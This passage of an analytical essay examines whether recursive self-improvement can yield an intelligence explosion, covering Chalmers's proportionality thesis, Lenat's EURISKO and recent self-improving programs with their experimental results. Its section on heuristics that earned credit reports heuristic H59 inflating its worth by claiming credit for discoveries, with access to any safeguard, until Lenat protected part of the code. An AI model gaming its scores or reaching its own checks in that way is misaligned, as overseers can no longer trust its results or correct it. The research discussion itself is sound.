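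Zhang and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement, so they judge a program only on a limited number of simulated steps. The machine can then always finish its evaluation, but it may reject a change whose benefits come later. A consistent formal system also can't prove its own soundness, so a machine that required proof couldn't fully certify a successor that reasons as it does. Here, too, they accept approximate trust over a limited period. They say that crossing the threshold does not guarantee rising performance.

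They conjecture that the threshold is necessary for sustained self-modification, at least in their formal model. It's less clear that real machines need to simulate themselves. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, one of Chalmers's commentators, made the stronger claim that designing a superhuman system requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that artificial evolution and machine learning might succeed without it. Natural selection produced better brains without simulating any of them, though it used a description encoded in DNA, so it fits von Neumann's picture better than Aleksander's.

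Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have crossed their threshold. One of their reasons is that a model has no established access to its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. An agent might rewrite the code around a model but not the model itself. This limits direct self-modification, but a system could still produce a better model by training a successor from scratch, which may require changing only the training code and data.

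### Chains without an end

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. There is a problem for which every program that solves it can be replaced by another that takes at most the logarithm of the first one's time on all sufficiently large inputs. If the first takes a million steps on such an input, the second takes at most about 20. The second program can be sped up in the same way, and so can every program after it.

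Blum's speed-up theorem therefore provides an endless chain of programs, each much faster than the last. But a self-improving machine can't use this chain, because no general procedure can turn a program for such a problem into the faster one that must exist. Each speed-up may also apply only to inputs far larger than any that will ever occur. Blum's problems are artificial, and Schmidhuber cites them to explain how one could construct cases in which a Gödel machine never finds a useful proof.

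When answers are quick to check, no program can beat universal search by more than a constant factor as inputs grow, so a chain like Blum's is impossible. Better heuristics should therefore bring large gains to a self-improving machine that can test its designs quickly, but not an infinite series of ever greater ones.

Any real machine has limited memory, so only finitely many different heuristics can fit in it. If each must be better than the last by a fixed standard, the chain must end. This hardly matters in practice, because there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible heuristics of 1,000 bytes, and a machine might become vastly more able than people long before it found the best one. The number of improvements a machine can make in a few decades is more important than whether the chain is infinite.

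### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gains in ability bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design able systems, comes closer to the claim that an explosion needs. Chalmers also gives a formal version. Let G(x) be the ability of system x, and let G′(x) be the greatest ability of any system that x could create. The thesis is that whenever a is more able than b,

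G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose people have an ability of 1 and can create a machine with an ability of 1.1. The machine is 10% more able than its designers, so it can create something at least 10% better than the best they could create, with an ability of at least 1.21. The next machine has an ability of at least 1.33, and the 49th passes 100. If a 10% gain in ability instead improved the best possible design by only 5%, the steps would shrink, as in McDermott's series.

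Chalmers notes that the thesis need hold for only one class of machines, provided that each member can create a better member of the same class. It also need hold only for steps of one size, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. G could measure something narrower than intelligence, such as programming ability, as long as increasing it also increases other abilities that people care about. These concessions make the thesis considerably more plausible, and finding one kind of machine that stops improving would not refute it.

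Even so, the thesis sets no time limit. G′(x) measures the best system that x could create, whether that takes a week or a thousand years. The thesis could be exactly true while every new design took twice as long as the last. It would then guarantee that each machine could eventually find the next design, but not that the gains kept up with the difficulty. Chalmers appeals to faster hardware, but that isn't enough if the work grows faster than the hardware's speed.

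In his 2012 reply, Chalmers says he is mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on the thesis.

### The superteacher

Someone at a discussion in Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher, taught by us, who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Those activities include training other teachers, so a superteacher could train a better teacher, who could then train an even better one. The parody's conclusion is that a "teaching explosion" would follow and far outstrip present-day education.

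Chalmers takes the parody seriously and suggests where it fails. It isn't clear that we can teach a superteacher. Even if we can, a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. At very high levels, the limited capacity of the human brain might make diminishing returns inevitable.

These are also ways in which Good's argument might fail. The parody has the same form as the original, and few people would accept its conclusion, so the form alone can't establish an intelligence explosion. Good's argument also needs the proportionality thesis as a premise. Defenders can reply that a machine designing its successor has advantages over a teacher. A teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, while a machine can give its successor more memory, a different architecture, and a copy of all its stored knowledge. These advantages make the extra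 premise more plausible for machines than for teachers, but they don't establish it.

### McDermott and the limits of one method

Chalmers answered Drew McDermott's objection about ever smaller gains by requiring a minimum step, but McDermott also questioned the methods that would produce the gains. Chalmers had argued that people would probably create human-level AI with an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain into a computer is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because researchers could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

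According to Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon, one of McDermott's arguments relies on an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. Roughly, P contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size, and NP contains those whose proposed answers a program can check that quickly. Whether a van has a route shorter than 100 kilometres is in NP, because anyone can add up the distances along a proposed route. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick method that solves every case. McDermott argued that if they do differ, extendible methods don't exist.

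Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that P and NP probably differ, but they object to McDermott's definition of an extendible method. It required the program produced at each step to solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems of a size that depends on the step, in one of the hardest classes in NP. An intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this reply. The reply is good because people can't solve every hard case either. A program that planned routes for 10,000 addresses and always came within 1% of the shortest would be far better than any human dispatcher, even if it never found the shortest route.

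Hard cases can still affect speed, despite this reply. If each extra address doubled the search and no shortcut existed, a machine twice as fast could handle only one more address in the same time. A machine whose progress depended on solving such problems exactly would slow down badly unless it could use the workarounds that one of Kruel's commenters suggested.

Selmer Bringsjord, another of Chalmers's commentators, also argued from the theory of computation. By Chalmers's account, Bringsjord held that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes what no ordinary computer can, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answers that the range from mice to Einstein may lie entirely within what ordinary computers can do, and that Bringsjord gives no reason to think people are near the limit of that ability. A machine could therefore use better and better heuristics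 without changing the class of problems it can solve in principle.

Muehlhauser accepted that his reply with Salamon did not answer everything in McDermott's paper, and considered Chalmers's reply adequate for the rest. As Chalmers describes it, McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers responds that his argument does not require such a method. He uses extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, which needs only a small extension.

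Chalmers doesn't expect a single extendible method to be enough to get all the way from there to superintelligence. He thinks it likely that as systems become more intelligent, "they will come up with new and better methods all the time". His answer to McDermott therefore relies on a chain of better methods, which he expects greater intelligence to produce. He may well be right, but he doesn't estimate how quickly the new methods would arrive or how much harder each would be to find.

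## What EURISKO showed about heuristics that write heuristics

Experiments can partly settle how quickly a machine could find new and better methods. Lenat ran the first direct test with two programs, AM in 1976 and EURISKO, which he developed over the next six years. AM used heuristics to explore mathematics, and EURISKO also used them to write new heuristics.

### How AM ran out of useful rules

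AM started with about 100 concepts from set theory and 243 rules that Lenat had written by hand. Each concept had about 20 blanks, such as its examples and generalisations, which made about 2,000 small tasks. AM worked on the task with the strongest reasons in its favour. One rule took any operation on a pair of things and tried it on two copies of the same thing, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another rule looked for inputs that give an operation an unusually small or large result. If the operation lists a number's divisors, this rule picks out the numbers with exactly two divisors (the primes) and those with exactly three (the squares of primes).

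*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. AM also found the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

But AM had no rules about numbers. Each concept inherited rules from the more general concepts above it. To find rules for pairs of primes such as 11 and 13, AM had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to the union of sets. Rules about sets gave little guidance on pairs of primes, and AM began to define useless things, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The same thing happened when Lenat added concepts from plane geometry, unless he also added new rules about geometry.

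### Lenat's theory of heuristics

A program that could write the missing rules would need some account of where good rules come from. Lenat describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight", meaning advice that would have saved time if someone had known it sooner. Such advice helps only if similar situations call for similar actions. Lenat makes this his central assumption, though he calls it a useful fiction. For example, drawing a diagram is a good way to test a guess in plane geometry, but it often misleads in topology, because people draw smooth curves and the guess may also cover jagged ones.

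If heuristics are compiled hindsight, a machine that enters a new field must run trials there before it can write good rules for it. The time and resources those trials take would then limit how fast a chain of heuristics that write better heuristics can grow.

Lenat also found a reason to doubt that a machine could get far by refining the rules it already has. When he, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe arranged AM's 243 rules from general to specific, most of the narrower rules were no more powerful in the cases they covered than the general ones above them. They replaced the hierarchy, which was 12 levels deep, with one of fewer than 50 rules and four levels. "Smack a projector if it makes a noise", for instance, adds nothing to "smack a device that is acting up". A rule about where to smack one particular model might be worth keeping, but only because it contains a new fact about that model's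 motor.

Lenat called this the shallow-tree problem and admitted it looked like a severe blow to his plans. He thought a narrower rule might still be faster or easier to explain, and that a machine could find new rules by analogy instead of by narrowing old ones. Even so, most mechanical refinements of a good rule are still worthless.

### Why heuristics were harder to change than mathematics

After AM, Lenat expected to add heuristics as one more field for the program to explore. *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the later program, reports that the results were repeatedly terrible. He eventually concluded that AM had succeeded partly by luck.

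AM modified short programs in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Each program tested whether something was an example of a concept. The test for a set of sets, for instance, took about two lines and checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes like this often produced useful mathematics.

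A heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts filled more than a page of code. Small changes to a page of code usually break it, so Lenat divided each heuristic into many small labelled parts. For example, he noticed that many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he gave the final message its own part. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of small change began to produce useful heuristics.

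### How EURISKO worked

EURISKO stored everything it worked on, including prime numbers, laser guns and heuristics, as frames, or records with named slots. A heuristic's slots held its conditions, actions, creator and running time, among other things. Each frame also had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with experience. In a war game, for example, the worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them.

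The program had an agenda of tasks for each topic, such as games or number theory. It chose a topic, took the most promising task and ran the heuristics that seemed relevant. Afterwards it recorded how long the task had taken and which rules had succeeded. If the task failed, it usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

EURISKO represented heuristics as frames too, so the same rules could modify them, and it needed no separate program to improve its rule-finder. As with the dispatcher's rule-finder, testing took the most work. Lenat says testing a new rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept.

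Lenat describes a heuristic, H12, that had been used successfully many times. EURISKO had a rule for generalising operations with such a record, so it added generalising H12 to its agenda. H12 had a quick check for whether it might be relevant, followed by a fuller check for whether it was. One rule changed the AND joining the quick check's conditions to OR, which produced a new heuristic, H12′, that passed the quick check much more often. But H12′ passed the full check no more often than H12, and the quick check took about as long as before, so the change only wasted time.

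EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, never generalising the quick check, and never changing the main connective in a slot. Since most such rules are too sweeping, EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how it performed. In the end it kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the one about the quick check.

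This is a real but modest link in a chain. An attempt to improve a heuristic produced a rule that helps with later attempts, but the rule only excludes one bad kind of change. It doesn't help find a good one, and Lenat gives no figure for the time it saved.

### The fleet contests

EURISKO's most famous success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In the US national tournament, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten possible values each, which allowed about 10⁵⁰ designs. Lenat added 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions and wrote design rules based on what distinguished the winners.

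By the time of the 1983 paper, EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computing time on this game. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so it can have simulated at most about 39,000 battles. At first it changed the designs at random, but its new rules soon guided the changes towards smaller, more numerous and more heavily armoured ships.

EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and armed with many small weapons. Most opponents had about 20 huge ships. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships and the enemy lost five in the first exchange of fire. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to the LessWrong wiki entry on the program,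 edited by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the organisers then told Lenat that they would cancel the contest if he entered a third time.

The second win matters more for the chain argument than the first, because a heuristic produced by one search made the next search easier. EURISKO had learned from its earlier battles the rule that the best choice in designing a fleet is usually near an extreme but not at it, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100. Most of its specific designs became illegal or useless in 1982, but this rule still held and quickly led to a nearly defenceless ship that played a key role in the new fleet.

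Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat admits that few of these findings would apply to real navies.

Lenat also helped improve the heuristics himself. After each night's run, he deleted those he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He attributes the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and says that neither could have won alone. The contests are therefore good evidence that a program can write useful heuristics, but poor evidence that EURISKO could have kept doing so without a person to remove the bad ones.

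### Chips, mathematics and its own code

Lenat also used EURISKO to design three-dimensional computer chips, which took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. James Gibbons, the project's chip expert, soon decided that the program was working at too low a level of detail, so the team changed it. After that, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Rules about symmetry led to a device that has only seven regions and computes two logical functions at once. EURISKO also produced a few useful rules about how to arrange wires and components.

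EURISKO ran for about 500 hours in mathematics and produced some 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 were interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and seven new kinds of slot. EURISKO spent roughly a quarter of its time trying to create heuristics and slots, so each useful heuristic or slot took about seven hours. One of the heuristics was to look for a fast way to reverse an operation even if the program would need it only once, because undoing a multiplication, for instance, takes much longer than multiplying. But EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had represented them too rigidly.

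Heuristics helped most clearly in a simulation of biological evolution. When mutations were random, Lenat says, the simulated animals hardly improved. EURISKO then identified which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and made rules to combine them, so a single generation might gain thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears. Progress became rapid, though Lenat gives no figures. This result is evidence against relying on random trial and error, at least with the computers of 1982.

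EURISKO could also change some of its own code. It learned, for example, that one of Lisp's tests for equality was faster than another, and substituted the faster test where it could. Most substitutions introduced errors, but a few were improvements. Lenat had hoped that the program would also improve the code that chose its tasks and rules, but its attempts always produced bugs.

### Heuristics that earned credit without being useful

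One heuristic, H59, reached a worth of 999 without contributing anything. Whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this sort of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

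Each heuristic in a chain can therefore score higher than the last without being better. The protected code kept the scores meaningful, but it also stopped EURISKO from improving every part of the system it used to improve itself. Another heuristic called for deleting every heuristic written by the machine, but luckily it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

### Why the chain stopped

Lenat's 1983 paper presents EURISKO as a success and doesn't report how its rate of discovery changed over time. It does report that as EURISKO ran out of things to try in Traveller, the agenda for the game shrank, and after some days the program merged it back into the agenda for games in general. Without figures for later discoveries, we can't estimate difficulty growth (g) or search growth (h). But EURISKO did not produce an intelligence explosion, and its critics and admirers have proposed several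 explanations.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argue that AM was limited by its failure to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Lenat attributed this failure to a growing mismatch between AM's concepts and the language that described them. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes to them stopped producing anything useful. EURISKO's smaller slots restored the match, but a new field might need new slots. On average, EURISKO created one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics.

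If this explanation is right, a chain of ever better heuristics may exist, but a machine can follow it only if it also keeps improving its representations. The evidence for this view is fairly good, because the same kinds of change failed on long pieces of code and worked on short ones. But Lenat also changed other things over six years, so this wasn't a clean experiment.

Haase (1987) argues in *Discovery Systems* that a program that forms new concepts must be able to use them to form more, or it will get stuck. He calls this requirement closure. A rule that defines the overlap between two concepts meets it, because the program can then take the overlap of the result with another concept. Haase came to this view at MIT while rebuilding Lenat's programs as a new one, Cyrano.

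One of AM's most important rules, CANONIZE, did not. AM could distinguish identical lists from lists that were merely the same size. CANONIZE replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same size became identical. A list of five Ts could then stand for the number five, though Lenat, not AM, named these lists "numbers". But CANONIZE could recognise only a few ways of grouping lists and do nothing further with a row of identical symbols. After it led AM from sets to arithmetic, AM never used it again.

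Haase argues that badly designed rules broke the chain and that better ones could repair it. But closure makes the search much larger. If a program combines 100 concepts in pairs, it gets 10,000 possible results, and pairing those gives 100 million. The program therefore needs good heuristics for choosing among them, and Haase says that Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show what these would be. His main example comes from AM, so it doesn't establish that EURISKO stopped for the same reason.

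A third explanation is that EURISKO knew too little. Alex_Altair and colleagues say that having to enter many concepts and starting heuristics for every new field greatly limited the program. This limitation led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts.

Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) gives an example of why such knowledge matters. Suppose a program has three rules for chemical spills, which recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, the program might replace it with lye in all three rules. Lye neutralises each acid, but with sulphuric acid it forms a soluble compound, whereas lime forms one that settles out. If the program had a record of why each rule recommended lime, it would change only the rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid. Without such knowledge, it has to identify harmful rule changes by trial, as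 EURISKO did with H12.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson found Lenat's own explanation plausible. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked "insight", his term for the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He described EURISKO as in one sense more recursive than people or natural selection, because its rules could change the rules that made changes. But each improvement led to too few further improvements to keep the process going. He compared this to a nuclear pile whose multiplication factor, k, is below 1.

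If Lenat is right that EURISKO lacked only facts, then a large enough collection of them should have let it keep improving its heuristics for longer, and programs built on language models, which start with far more knowledge, should get further. If Yudkowsky is right that it lacked insight, more facts would not be enough. But his explanation is hard to test unless someone can identify insight independently of success. Otherwise it comes close to saying that EURISKO stopped because its heuristics weren't good enough.

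EURISKO may instead have stopped because no adequate chain exists. The shallow-tree problem fits this view best, since it suggests that most refinements of a rule add nothing. But EURISKO tried only a few of the possible ways to write heuristics, on computers far slower than today's. Its failure to take off shows that a program's ability to modify its own heuristics is not enough for an explosion, but it is weak evidence that a better program would fail too.

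### The recovered code

For decades nobody could test these explanations properly. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complain in *AM* that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and that programs of this kind give other researchers no stable base to build on. Haase credits Lenat with an unusual effort to learn from AM's failures. But the computer scientist Tom Dietterich considers AM a methodological failure, because no follow-up studies established what caused its successes and failures.

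Lenat kept EURISKO's code private and later said he had no copy. He died in August 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, by White_Flame, recounts how a search that November for file names from Lenat's thesis turned up AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller. They were in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, and had been password-protected until his death. White_Flame thinks the code may be complete.

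Another programmer, seveno4, later ran EURISKO "with almost no changes", according to White_Flame. The programmer's public code repository, *EURISKO*, gives instructions for running it in Medley, a modern version of the system Lenat used. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports any discoveries from these runs, so the runs have not yet shown why EURISKO stopped. Someone could now leave EURISKO running for weeks without deleting its bad heuristics each morning, and count how many hours it takes to find each new heuristic worth keeping.

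## What current self-improving programs show

Programs built on language models draw on far more knowledge than EURISKO did, so researchers can use them to test Lenat's view that a lack of knowledge stopped it. The evidence from each program depends on which parts of itself it may change, who judges the changes, whether later versions find improvements more easily than earlier ones, and where the gains level off. Researchers usually report how well the final program does its ordinary task. They much less often test whether the part that makes the improvements gets better at making them, which is where a chain of better heuristics would have to appear.

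### Searches with a fixed improver

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, made mathematical discoveries by searching through programs with the help of a language model. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, then scores the new programs. Only correct programs with high scores join the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). AlphaEvolve also keeps the programs varied, for example in length and complexity.

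AlphaEvolve can change the solution but not its own search method. People judge the changes indirectly, by writing the evaluator, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator for the van dispatcher is easier to write, because everyone agrees that a shorter route is better.

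AlphaEvolve's record results in mathematics are good evidence that a fixed method with a quick test can achieve a lot. They are weaker evidence that a machine can succeed without good heuristics, because AlphaEvolve's language model is itself a very good heuristic. It generates the sort of changes a programmer might try, and presumably far more of these work than random edits would.

Some of AlphaEvolve's results could help its own search. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and kernels for multiplying matrices. A kernel is a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip, and multiplying matrices is most of the computation in training a language model. Better scheduling leaves more computers free for trials, and faster kernels shorten the training of the model that proposes the next programs.

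But people have to install these improvements and train the new model, and the search method stays the same. In the waiting-time model, the savings raise the number of trials (m) but don't change the productivity of each trial (q) until a better language model arrives. A single saving that allows 1% more trials does little if difficulty grows by 14% per step, as it appears to for chips in Bloom's figures. To test whether the new language model closes the loop by raising q, someone could run AlphaEvolve with the old and new models on the same problems, with the same number of trials.

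How a program organises its search also affects its results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source search of the same type, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it beat two other open-source searches on six of nine problems. Search heuristics can therefore still be improved, but in this case people made the improvements.

Dream-RSI does part of that job. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it writes down its exploration policy, meaning its rules for what to try next, and improves the policy by replaying records of earlier searches. It then uses the new policy in real searches, while the underlying coding agent stays the same. Replays are a promising way to test meta-heuristics with less computation, since the machine doesn't have to run a full search for each one. But the records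 don't cover places no earlier search went, so a replay may undervalue a policy that explores somewhere new.

### Improvers that rewrite themselves

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, starts with a short seed improver, which uses a language model to improve whatever code it receives. The seed works on its own code to produce a new version, which then works on its own code, and so on. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) scores each candidate by how much it improves solutions to ordinary tasks. STOP's designers reasoned that an improver that does this well is more likely to be good at improving improvers too.

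*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined the evidence in 114 studies of self-improving AI and also reviewed STOP. In STOP's experiments, the original and rewritten improvers received the same tasks and initial solutions. The rewritten improver did better with GPT-4 as the language model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which are weaker. The recursive procedure was the same in each case, so the ability to rewrite itself was not enough to make the program better. The result fits Lenat's explanation of EURISKO, since GPT-4 has more knowledge than the other models, but it fits Yudkowsky's equally well, since GPT-4 is also better at reasoning.

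The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. In each round it selects agents from an archive, lets them modify their own code, and tests the results on programming problems. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains that every agent keeps some chance of selection, however low its score, so a mediocre version can still become the ancestor of a good one. The archive helps keep the search from getting stuck, as hill-climbing searches can.

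The machine's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from about 20% to about 50%. OpenAI has since found that many of the problems it audited have tests that reject correct solutions. The first and last versions faced the same faulty tests, so the finding that the score rose is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because modifying an agent's code is a programming task, so a better programmer should be better at it. But humans still control one step, a fixed procedure that reads the agent's code and the record of its failures, then writes an instruction on what to improve. Programming skill also doesn't guarantee skill at improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that the best agent so far may not be the one that produces the strongest descendants. This is Walsh's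 distinction between ability at a task and the ability to improve.

Two successors are designed to select for the second ability directly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) separates a branch's present score from the rate at which it produces better versions. This selection should favour better improvers, but each evaluation requires many more trials because the machine has to wait for the descendants.

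*Skill∞* (2026) avoids the wait but still needs many trials. Its improver follows a written procedure called a meta-skill. The program scores a meta-skill by using it to improve several ordinary skills and averaging the gains. Scoring one meta-skill therefore takes several complete searches, much as the dispatcher needed 3,000 route searches to test one rule-finder.

### An improver with no fixed instructions

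*Hyperagents* describes a program designed to improve its own improver even when its task has nothing to do with programming. Getting better at writing poems, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. The program contains both a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can rewrite all of it, including the meta agent itself. The first version was deliberately simple. Its task agent called the language model once and returned the answer, and its meta agent was told only to modify any part of the code.

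The program could change its prompts, memory, tools and control flow, but not the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change the rule for choosing parents from the archive. A typical run of 100 rounds used an estimated 84 million tokens, or pieces of words. Testing the changes used about 51 million of these, and writing them used about 33 million.

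The new program gained no advantage on the Polyglot programming benchmark from full control over its improver. Its score rose from 8% to 27%, while the older Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 14% to 31%. This is unsurprising, because people had designed the older machine's fixed improvement step specifically for programming.

The other two tasks were to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and to write reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's behavior as it learns. The table gives median scores from five runs, measured on tasks that the program had not used while improving itself.

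| Version | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0 | 0.060 |
| Improver can change | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver frozen | 0 | 0.213 |
| Improver can change, but no archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Freezing the improver made the results much worse on both tasks, but the zero scores exaggerate the difference. The starting program scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the correct format would score about 0.5. The improver that could change therefore gained about 0.2 over random guessing, and it also made a small fix to the format that the frozen improver usually failed to make in 100 rounds.

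The robot task gives a fairer comparison because the frozen improver did make progress there. But many of the starting program's reward functions failed to run, so part of the gain again came from fixing basic errors.

The last row of the table is the more demanding comparison, between the self-modifying program and the version that people had adapted to each task. The self-modifying program had a higher median, but the difference was not statistically significant. The program usefully replaced some human engineering but did not clearly surpass it.

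### Why a frozen improver is not a complete test

A program that improves faster than a copy whose improver is frozen might not have a better improver. Chen and colleagues give the example of two programs, A and B, that have the same score, where any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one appears 0.7 better even though the two are equally good. In a frozen-improver experiment, the two runs soon produce different programs, so the two improvers are no longer working on the same program.

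An improver may also be getting better even though its program's gains are shrinking, because the program is approaching the highest possible score. A longer record of the same run can't show whether this is the case. To find out, researchers have to give the earlier and later improvers identical starting programs and equal budgets, then test what each produces.

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, of which 90 called their own system recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 26 claimed a better improver. Of those 26, 23 included some relevant comparison, and the new method did better in 22. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets.

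That count is one of the more reliable results in the audit, because a second coder checked the improver comparisons without seeing the first set of judgements. An AI assistant did most of the other coding, and it was often wrong. In a sample of 30 studies, it disagreed with a human coder 177 times, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of those cases. The audit also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a similar one, so it may have missed good tests described in other terms.

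### One link of the chain

*Hyperagents* contains perhaps the clearest test of whether a better improver stays better on a new task. The researchers took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to build a program that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues objected that the task agent had moved to the new task along with the improver, so either could have caused the gain. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* separates their effects.

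| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The improver accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and its worst run was about as good as the best run without it. A search in two fields therefore produced an improver that was better at finding improvements in a third, which is one link of the kind the chain argument requires.

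The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did nearly as well on the original tasks, but its agents gained almost nothing on the new one. Scores on the original tasks alone would not have revealed this difference between the two systems' improvers.

The improver's advantage came partly from practices it had acquired. It recorded how each version had scored and kept notes on what had worked and why. In an earlier run, it noted that a change to the paper reviewer had gone too far. The reviewer had accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. The next change set explicit criteria for rejection. EURISKO had also learned from failed changes, as with H12, but the language model could write down a diagnosis and a plan as well.

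The size of the link is harder to judge. The starting program for mathematics also scored zero because of its format, and there are only four possible grades, so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.25. Much of the gain may therefore come from a simple formatting fix that the original improver repeatedly failed to make. But the evolved improver can do more than that. When the researchers combined an evolved improver with an existing grader designed by people, 200 rounds of further self-modification raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56% to 60%. A matching run with the original improver would show how much of that four-point gain came from the evolved one.

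A second link is much less clear. The researchers also let the evolved improvers keep changing themselves for 200 rounds on the mathematics task, and compared them with the simple original, which could now change itself too. The original nearly caught up, scoring 0.610 to the evolved improvers' 0.640, a difference that is not statistically significant. The evolved improvers had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds without changing themselves, so the extra rounds and the freedom to change added very little. The task may have left little room for improvement, since the grader designed by people scored 0.670 on the same test.

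Two tests from September 2026 start from stronger improvers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system with three levels. The first changes the AI system, the second decides which changes to make, and the third revises how the second decides. Chen and colleagues report that the developers made two copies of one system and gave one to the original improver and the other to the updated improver, with equal budgets. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

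In the model's terms, if points are a fair measure of search, one update made each trial about 1.5 times as productive. If every step brought a similar update and the number of trials stayed constant, progress would accelerate as long as difficulty grew by a factor of less than 1.5 per step. The experiment does not measure how fast difficulty grows, because both improvers started from the same system. It also does not show whether the next update would be as large.

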